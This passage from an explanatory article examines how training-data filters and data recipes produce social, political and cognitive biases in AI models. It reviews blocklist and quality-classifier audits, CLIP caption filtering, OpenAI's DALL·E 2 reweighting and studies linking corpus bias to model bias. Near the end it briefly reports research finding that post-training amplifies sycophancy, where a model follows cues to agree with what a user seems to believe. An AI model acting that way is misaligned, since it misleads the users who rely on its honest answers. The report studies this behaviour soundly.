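| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

The researchers describe these figures as percentages of the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they show which filter caught the sentences about a group, not how often sentences about that group are removed from ordinary text. Suppose the filters flag 10 out of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 out of 1,000 about another, and the blocklist catches half of the flagged sentences for each. The blocklist's rate would be 50% for both groups, though the second group loses ten times as many sentences.

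The numbers don't quite fit that description either, because each row would add up to at least 100 if every sentence had at least one flag. The row for cisgender people adds up to 77.3, so more than a fifth of those sentences can't have had a flag from any of the four filters. The safest reading of 76.8% against 48.5% is that the blocklist was responsible for a larger share of the flags on transgender mentions, which doesn't mean that a corpus loses transgender mentions 1.6 times as often.

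The strangest result is for Central America, where the blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences and HateBERT 0.4%. The paper's appendix reports these rates but doesn't explain them. Part of the contrast comes from how the sentences were selected. If each sentence had at least one flag, and the other three filters caught at most 8.7% between them, the blocklist must have caught at least 91.3%. This doesn't explain why the blocklist matched so many sentences about Central America. The cause might be pornographic pages that use nationalities as search terms, or a single site repeated many times, but the researchers didn't test either idea.

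Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, but one student wanted to keep the sentence for people with warts.

The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but two people who usually answer "keep" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The students' kappa was 0.46, which is moderate. The team had also deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5% probably overstates how often filters are wrong about ordinary pages. The students' reasons could also conflict. They chose to remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it treated sex workers as commodities,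 but to keep one for call girls because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

### Quality classifiers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter counts words and short phrases in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and converts the total into a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

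Here the x's are the counts, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A phrase tends to get a positive weight if it is more common in Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit than in a random sample of Common Crawl. "High quality" therefore means similar to those sources, whose authors and readers don't represent the public as a whole. In 2016, for instance, 71% of Reddit's users were men.

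The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

They then compared each school's average score with facts about its area. Scores were higher in urban, educated and wealthy places, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values added about 1 point, other things being equal, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But the effects add up, so by the fitted coefficients, a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults near the school have degrees, would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter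 as much.

There is little sign that the score picked out more accurate or better writing, which might have made its uneven effect on different groups acceptable. Scores for 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones did not differ significantly. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the score depended far more on the essay question than on the examiner's mark. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction.

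A filter's preferences depend on its reference texts. The GPT-3 filter favours longer documents, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that favoured shorter ones when its positive examples came from OpenOrca, a collection for training assistants. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) explains that many newer filters learn to imitate a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. A Wikipedia-like style can sway one of these filters, the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

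Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, examined whose web pages such preferences exclude. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page, and tested ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. When a filter modelled on GPT-3's removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed a third of those by home inspectors and almost a quarter of those by estate agents, but relatively few of those by journalists and game developers. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' under every filter, partly because many companies' pages were lists of products. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations have professional editors.

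Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two quality classifiers on the same samples as their harm filters, so the effects of both on women's share of all mentions can be compared. The figures below combine their Western and post-colonial groups.

| Filter | Men removed | Women removed | Women's share (21.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
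| Perspective API | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The blocklist removed women at nearly twice the rate of men but lowered women's share by only 0.3 percentage points. The Reddit-based quality classifier raised women's share by about 3 points. The study covers only people famous enough to have a database entry, and its blocklist removed single sentences, whereas C4 drops whole pages, so the blocklist's real effect may be larger. Still, the ratio of removal rates does not reliably predict the effect on shares. The Dolma classifier removed women at about three times the rate of men but lowered their share by only about 0.1 points, because it removed so little.

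Quality filters are also a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

### Language detectors

Language detectors can also remove English pages. With one detector that Lucy and colleagues tested, pages associated with Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to fail the English filter as pages associated with Northern Europe. The detectors sometimes misclassified English text that contained foreign names of people, places or products. Other pages mixed languages, for instance by giving the same information in English and Chinese, and a detector that scores a whole page at once handles these badly. Asian pages still scored lower after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The sample contained only pages that another detector had already rated as more likely English than not, so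 the gap in a raw crawl could be wider.

### Matching pictures with captions

Image datasets need a different quality filter, because many captions on the web have little to do with their pictures. The usual tool is CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of numbers u and a caption into another list v. The filter calculates their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DataComp, a benchmark for building image datasets, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

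Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp. CLIP had learned from English captions, and the filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions in a test sample. This would raise the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. The filter generally kept a smaller share of pairs from websites in non-Western countries, and of pairs whose captions included words such as "lesbian" and "transgender".

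To study gender, the team used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the sex and age of people in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter removed an especially large share of the pictures of older women, but among people under 20 it kept more girls than boys. To study race, the researchers grouped faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. The filter kept the smallest share of pictures in the Asian group, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups.

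Guesses about sex and race from a photograph can be wrong, and more often for some groups than for others. A lower keep rate also doesn't prove that CLIP handles the people in the pictures differently. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions, which any sensible filter that matches captions to pictures would reject. Stock photo sites, which sell pictures by describing them, had some of the highest keep rates. Hong and colleagues suspect that the filter partly recreates CLIP's own training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company has never released those data.

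### DALL·E 2: from the filter to the model

These audits cover only the training set, so they can't show how a filter changes a model's behaviour or its stereotype score. In 2022, OpenAI described an experiment that traced a filter's effect on the model. The company was preparing DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and wanted to keep graphic violence and sexual images out of the data.

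The team began with a few hundred labelled examples for each category, trained classifiers on them, and asked people to label more images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly every bad image, even if that meant many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

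To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the drop was larger for "woman" because the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifiers may have been biased.

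The difference in word counts seems too small to explain the CEO pictures alone. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 47.8% of their combined count afterward. Either the filters removed a much larger share of pictures of women in business than of other pictures of women, or the model amplified the change. OpenAI gave no counts of the generated CEOs, so it is hard to say more.

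#### The repair

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting the filtered data. Its example is a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, say 400 photographs of each. A filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving 200 cats and 100 dogs. Counting each dog photograph twice in the training loss gives cats and dogs equal total weight again.

With real images, nobody has a list of all the categories that a filter has disturbed. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered sets, and had it estimate which set each image came from. Each image that had survived the filter got the weight

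P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered one. If the classifier recognises only the kind of animal, it should give a dog a 60% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, since (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. The dog's weight is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the same calculation gives a cat a weight of 0.75. The 100 dogs now have a total weight of 150, and so do the 200 cats.

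This reweighting works only if the classifier does not learn the filter's exact rule, which OpenAI warned a powerful classifier might do. In the example, each surviving photograph is one of 800 in the unfiltered set and one of 300 in the filtered set. A classifier that could identify exactly which photographs had survived would give them all the same weight, 300/800, and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could learn broad categories but not the exact rule.

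After reweighting, both "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original frequencies. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples that had gone wrong. But the unfiltered model also drew mostly men as CEOs. Reweighting removes only the bias that a filter adds, and it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has deleted entirely.

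### What filters prevent

Some material should be kept out of a training set regardless of how removing it changes each group's share of the data. Hong and colleagues report that LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned web images, was withdrawn in December 2023 after a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Their own results suggest that filters can be too weak. DataComp's makers had already removed text that their software had flagged as sexually explicit. Hong's team still found 211 explicit captions when they checked about 4,100 image-caption pairs from websites with adult or violent content. The CLIP filter, which wasn't designed to remove explicit material, let 11 of them through.

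A group can also benefit when a filter removes pages about it. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers whether pages in African American English were appropriate for a language model to imitate, and whether they reinforced stereotypes. The version of C4 filtered with the blocklist had fewer inappropriate pages and fewer that reinforced stereotypes. The speakers still judged 28.9% of the remaining pages inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping, but they agreed with one another little or not at all on these two questions. Lucy and colleagues add that some website owners would rather not have their pages in a training set.

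The experience with DALL·E 2 favours narrower filters over none for preventing harm, though whether larger models need filters for their general ability is a separate dispute. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and, by its account, reduced the bias against generating women. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. That result can't be attributed to the filters alone, because ChatGPT was rewriting users' requests before the image model received them.

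## How much of a model's bias do its data explain?

Training data predict much of the gender bias in some image models, and language models pick up stereotypes very early in training, but nobody has a single percentage for how much bias comes from data. The best-known figure, 60–70%, measures how well a dataset predicts which roles a model links to women or to men, not how much bias the data caused. Changing the data and retraining the model gives better evidence of cause, but such experiments are expensive, and most of them compare similar corpora.

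### What an audit of outputs can't show

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. The existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another). They therefore built a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into darker and lighter halves. The error rates were:

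| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The bias may well come from training the companies' programs on too few photographs of dark-skinned women, but Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't check, because the companies' documentation made "no mention of what training data was used". The two skewed collections they had measured were test sets, so they don't show what the companies trained on.

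"Gender Shades" weakened one rival explanation, that differences in picture quality caused the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, and their poses varied less. But South Africa's parliament has both light-skinned and dark-skinned members, photographed in much the same way. On the South African portraits alone, Microsoft's program still got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes.

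Other explanations remained possible. Each company had chosen a decision threshold that outsiders couldn't adjust, and a different threshold might have changed the gaps. Dark skin alone can't explain the gaps, because Face++ was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might have had too few examples of certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman, but only the companies could have tested this.

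Audits of language models also have trouble separating the causes of bias. *Sima AIunty* (2026) examined caste bias in how five language models judge marriage matches. The models differed in size, training data and post-training, so the paper presents its explanation of their different results only as a hypothesis. It also lists comparisons that could separate the causes: the same model before and after post-training, prompts with and without the identity of the person judging the match, and models whose training data are known to contain different amounts of text about caste.

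Frauen and colleagues give a simple example of how records can mislead. Some services use a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models. If the router sends the hardest questions to the largest model, the records may show the largest model doing worst. In their notation, the effect of choosing a instead of a′ is

E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]

where Y(a) is the outcome that choice a would produce and E means the average. Here, a and a′ could be two training sets and Y a stereotype score. An audit of a finished model observes the outcome for one training set, often an unknown one, and never sees the other.

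### Gender in captioned pictures

When the training data are public, researchers can at least check whether a model's bias matches the bias in the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues did this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) for a collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures used to train image models. Captions often don't mention the sex of the people shown, so the team had to label it.

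They used software to find the people in each picture, and had three vision-language models label a sample of three million. They trained a classifier on 100,000 of these examples, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label almost 200 million people. About 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. When two people checked 648 pictures, they found no cases where the classifier had confused a man with a woman, though it sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

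The classifier's labels showed that the data associated some groups with crime. Among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, people labelled as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and people labelled as Black about one and a half times as often.

To compare the data with models, the team used lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The longer list had 2,261 words that were common enough in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of pictures that showed women, counting only pictures that showed only women or only men. They then looked for the same associations between words and gender in two kinds of model.

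One was CLIP, the caption-matching model, in versions trained on LAION-400M. For each word c, the team calculated

d(c) = (average match with pictures of women − average match with pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the matches

The other was Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For each word, the team collected 100 pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted the women.

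#### What R-squared measures

The team summarised the comparison with R², pronounced "R squared". Suppose we plot every word as a point, with the dataset's bias on one axis and the model's on the other, and draw the straight line that fits best. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the model's bias for word i, ŷᵢ is what the line predicts, and ȳ is the model's average bias over all the words. If the line predicts every word perfectly, R² is 1. If it does no better than guessing the average every time, R² is 0.

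For a standard CLIP model, R² was 0.71 when the researchers measured the model's bias with pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other sources. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The claim that data predict 60–70% of gender bias is based on these results. The fit was worse for a shorter list of words, probably because the list included many adjectives that also describe things other than people.

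With an R² of 0.64, the line's typical error is still 60% as large as the error from guessing the average every time. This is because R² is based on squared errors, and the square root of the remaining 36% is 0.6.

R² also doesn't show whether the model amplifies the data's bias. Suppose women make up 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the people in a dataset's pictures of four occupations, and 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of those in a model's pictures of the same occupations. The model has doubled every departure from an equal split, but R² is still 1 because a straight line predicts the model's percentages perfectly from the data's.

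Some of the unexplained 30–40% is noise, and some may come from the data indirectly, so it would also be wrong to attribute all of it to the model. With 100 generated pictures per word, chance alone can easily move the share of women by five percentage points. The data may have an indirect effect when, for example, a word often appears beside another word that is linked to men. Girrbach and colleagues fitted curves as well as straight lines, but this raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

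#### Why prediction isn't proof of cause

Models can't have caused the pattern in a dataset they trained on. But the dataset and a model's behaviour could match for reasons other than training on those particular pictures. Stable Diffusion, for example, trained on parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection than LAION-400M. Yet LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as it predicted the bias of CLIP models that had trained on LAION-400M.

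The most likely reason is that the two collections are similar and probably overlap. Any other large sample of captioned web pictures might have predicted the bias nearly as well, because it would reflect the same web and society. To measure how much bias the data cause, researchers have to change the pictures and retrain the model, as OpenAI did when it tested the filters for DALL·E 2.

The 60–70% figure also applies only to gender. Girrbach and colleagues report that their results on race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white. The classifier gave more than half of the people no clear racial label and labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group. Perceived race is hard to label consistently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.654 between the two human annotators and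 0.638 between them and the classifier.

### Political stances

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for political opinions. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three language models whose training data are public and don't overlap. They randomly sampled documents from each dataset and used two other language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

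| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example responses | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse responses | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

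Most text has no political lean, but where there is one, it is more often to the left. The real ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher than those measured, because in a test on news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

A document can lean left without mentioning migration, so the team also measured stances on eight policy issues. If s documents support a policy and o oppose it, the corpus's stance is (s − o) / (s + o), so thirty documents in favour and ten against would give 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week, from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, and averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

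Models generally gave the strongest support to the policies that their training corpora supported most strongly. The average correlation between corpus and model was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The exception was Pythia, with a correlation of 0.66 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so its stances are hard to measure.

Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal. A sceptic might go further, because the pretraining corpora's stances are so alike, correlating with one another at an average of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate with the other corpus at 0.71 or more, even if it never trained on it. The results therefore can't show whether a model learned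 its opinions from its own corpus in particular or would have learned them from any large collection of English text.

Several teams collected and filtered text in different ways, but the resulting corpora leaned in the same direction on all eight issues. They differed only in how strongly they leaned, most clearly on foreign and economic policy. Ordinary filtering evidently does little to change the overall political direction of English web text.

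### When stereotypes appear

Finished models offer only one comparison each. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They calculated stereotype scores with two standard tests. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences, one of which might be about old people being unable to learn new tricks and the other about young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 examples, including one that describes Italians as either lazy or diligent. A pair counts as stereotyped if

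log P(stereotyped sentence) / its length > log P(opposite sentence) / its length

where P is the probability that the model gives the sentence and length is measured in bytes.

In Olmo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. In an extra run with more frequent checkpoints, the score was 46.1% before training, 55.9% after 10,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000. It rose along with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, then stayed fairly level.

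Before training, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the pairs about religion. It had not yet learned anything about any religion, so some other feature of the sentences, perhaps their length, must have decided the result. By step 20,000 the score had doubled to 41.4%, which still looks like a preference against stereotypes if 50% is neutral. Scores for particular kinds of bias are therefore easier to interpret as changes than as absolute levels.

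Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the model's preferences matched its corpus. They measured how strongly two words go together using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v))]

If "Italy" and "lazy" appear within 40 words of each other twice as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 1. Subtracting the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that shows which way the corpus leans. The team adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. The corpus's lean didn't predict the model's preferences at the start of training, but it did from step 2,000 onwards, on both tests and in both Olmo 2 and Pythia.

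This is better evidence than a match between a corpus and a finished model, because the match appears while the model is learning from the corpus. That makes it very hard to argue that the stereotypes come from the network's design alone, but it doesn't show how much a different corpus would have changed them.

### Changing the recipe or the seed

Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 data recipes to find out how much of a model's bias its data explain. To see how much bias scores vary when the data stay the same, they first took ten versions of Pythia 410M, a model with about 410 million parameters, that differed only in their seed. A seed is a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

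The overall CrowS-Pairs scores ran from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points, compared with 0.84 on StereoSet. The scores for physical appearance varied far more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, a spread of 19.44 points. But only 72 pairs concern physical appearance, so the spread amounts to 14 pairs. Ten rounds of 72 coin tosses would typically produce a spread of about 18 points. Someone who compared only two of these models could easily mistake chance for an effect of the data.

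The 25 recipes came from DataDecide, a family of models with about a billion parameters each and the same design and training budget. Some recipes used different corpora, while others removed a source, mixed two corpora or applied a stricter quality filter. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.77 points. StereoSet scores ranged from 59.4% to 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.14. Here are the results for filters on two corpora:

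| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Common Crawl | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Top 20% by a quality classifier | 58.44% | 62.73% |
| Top 10% by the same classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| Top 20% by the same classifier | 59.45% | 62.77% |
| Top 10% by the same classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| Top 10% by an educational-quality classifier | 55.40% | 60.30% |
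| Top 3% by the educational-quality classifier | 52.00% | 59.97% |

Keeping only the top 10% of the data, as ranked by the quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on the other, DCLM-Baseline. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a filter's effect depends on the corpus. That is plausible, but the evidence for opposite effects is weak. If random seeds affect these models as much as they affect Pythia, two models trained on identical data would typically differ by about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2), so the 1.85-point drop could be chance. A milder version of the filter didn't lower the score on DCLM-Baseline, and the top 10% filter raised the StereoSet score on both corpora.

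The educational-quality classifier had a clearer effect. Keeping only its top 3% lowered the CrowS-Pairs score on DCLM-Baseline by 7.15 points, about four times the typical difference between two seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Educational pages may contain fewer casual remarks about groups of people, or a model trained on such a narrow selection may be worse at judging everyday sentences, which would weaken all its preferences. The StereoSet score fell by only about two points.

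The proportions in which two corpora are mixed also seem to have had an effect. As the share of DCLM-Baseline in a mixture with Dolma 1.7 rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 56.2% to 57.7%, 58.56%, 58.62% and 59.2%. Most of these increases are too small to mean much on their own, but five unrelated scores would fall into that order by chance only once in 120 times. The StereoSet scores followed no such order. Removing Reddit, which people might expect to be a major source of prejudice, changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score by only 0.1 points.

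#### What similar scores do and don't imply

Most recipes ended up within a few points of one another, and their patterns of bias across groups were broadly similar. This may be because the recipes themselves are similar. Most of their text is English and comes from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, and several recipes are subsets or blends of others. If every corpus links nurses with women, every model will learn the link, and comparing the models will show no effect of the data even if the data are the only cause.

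The experiment measures the effect of selecting different text from the English web, but it can't measure the effect of using a corpus without the stereotypes, or one from a society with different stereotypes. Similarly, a study of 25 villages that all drink from one river could find little difference in disease between them, even if the river made many people sick.

It is also hard to say how much of the variation between recipes comes from the data rather than the random seed. If the seed affected the DataDecide models' scores as much as it affected Pythia's, it would account for nearly half of the variance between recipes (1.21² / 1.77² ≈ 0.47). But the seed experiment used a smaller model, trained on a different corpus, with an average score of 51.3% instead of 57.2%. The recipe experiment used only one seed per recipe. A fair comparison would require training the same model on every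 recipe with several seeds, which multiplies the number of training runs. Frauen and colleagues note that retraining a model even once for every candidate mixture is often infeasible.

### Pretraining or post-training?

In Yahia and colleagues' tests, post-training did little to change the stereotypes that models had already picked up. Before and after post-training, they measured how much more probability each of three small models assigned to stereotyped sentences. Across gender, race and profession, the changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 14.1%, with no consistent direction.

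They also looked inside the models. They gave a model a sentence such as the one about Italy and added random noise to its internal numbers for the word "Italy", which weakened the stereotyped preference. Then they restored the original numbers at one point in the network and measured how much of the lost preference returned:

(restored preference − disturbed preference) / (original preference − disturbed preference)

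A result of 1 means all of it came back. When the restored numbers came from the other version of the model, before or after post-training, the result for the group word in the first layer changed by at most 0.024. The two versions seem to represent the stereotypes in almost the same way.

Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing requires changes to pretraining, but their evidence isn't enough to show this. They studied ordinary post-training, most of which aims to make a model helpful, and didn't test post-training designed to reduce stereotypes. They also measured the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and an assistant may assign a sentence a high probability without ever writing it to a user.

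#### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a neater design to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. It tests 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. These aren't social biases, though a few, such as stereotyping, come close.

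The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two instruction datasets that developers had used to fine-tune them. They repeated each combination three times with different seeds. Biases that came from the instruction data should be similar across models fine-tuned on the same data, and biases that came from pretraining should be similar across models with the same pretrained base.

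They described each model by its 32 bias scores and measured how well the models formed groups with the silhouette score:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Grouping the models by pretrained base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The models clustered more by base than by instruction data, but even 0.104 is weak clustering. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same tendency.

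The design separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, but it can't isolate the effect of the pretraining data because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Fine-tuning also had a larger effect than the paper's title suggests. In one test of whether prior beliefs interfere with judging an argument, OLMo's score moved from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, while T5's moved from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither model showed much bias before fine-tuning. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most versions kept the direction of bias associated with their base model, so pretraining seems to have set the direction of a bias that appeared only after fine-tuning.

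#### Biases that post-training creates or strengthens

Other biases depend much more on post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied cases where a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, such as when it agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. Pretrained models almost never followed such hints. Their internal representations contained a weak trace of the tendency, and post-training made that trace three to five times stronger.

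*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced social bias through the post-training of video generators. Developers collect people's choices between pictures, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the generator to earn higher rewards. Both collections of choices the team examined favoured images of white people, and neither was neutral about gender. Reward models trained on them exaggerated these preferences.

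The team then adjusted one video generator with different reward models and gave it prompts such as "a person is baking", which don't specify gender or ethnicity. Reward models that scored men higher led to more men in the videos, and those that scored women higher led to more women. Because the generator started out the same each time, this is good evidence that post-training caused the change. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos, so some labels may be wrong.

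These findings conflict less than they seem to, since each bias probably depends most on the stage that trains the behaviour in question. A stereotype score measures which sentences a model gives higher probability, and pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Agreeing with a user matters mainly once a model has become an assistant. Training with a reward model directly reinforces the kinds of picture that people chose.

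Bias from post-training is also bias from data, because the example responses and human choices used in post-training are training data that somebody selected. In Ceron and colleagues' study, Olmo 3's example responses contained a smaller share of political text than its pretraining corpus, but that text leaned further left, and its stances were significantly stronger on five of the eight issues. The model already leaned left before post-training, so the two stages pushed it in the same direction.

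The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also blurring. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier, post-trained Qwen models to filter and balance its pretraining data and to write some of it. A bias that one model acquired in post-training can therefore enter the next model's pretraining data.

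## What makes a system biased when the data stay the same?

Engineers can make a system treat groups differently without changing the training data. They can have it predict a different quantity, shrink the model, train it for longer, move the threshold at which it reports a match, or give it new instructions once it is in use. Several of these choices do the most harm to groups that are already scarce in the data, so the bias often can't be traced to a single cause. But in some well-documented cases, more data of the same kind would have made no difference.

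### Is bias "a data problem"?

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that generates sharp faces from blurry ones, and it returned the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. PULSE used a face generator that had learned mostly from photographs of white people, and LeCun predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written "Gender Shades", replied that she was tired of this framing and that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to dataset bias.

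LeCun answered that he had been talking only about PULSE. He listed other possible sources of bias, including the model's design, its training objective and the way people deploy it. So the two disagreed more about which cause to stress and who should worry than about what can cause bias. LeCun thought bias was a more pressing problem for engineers who build products than for researchers.

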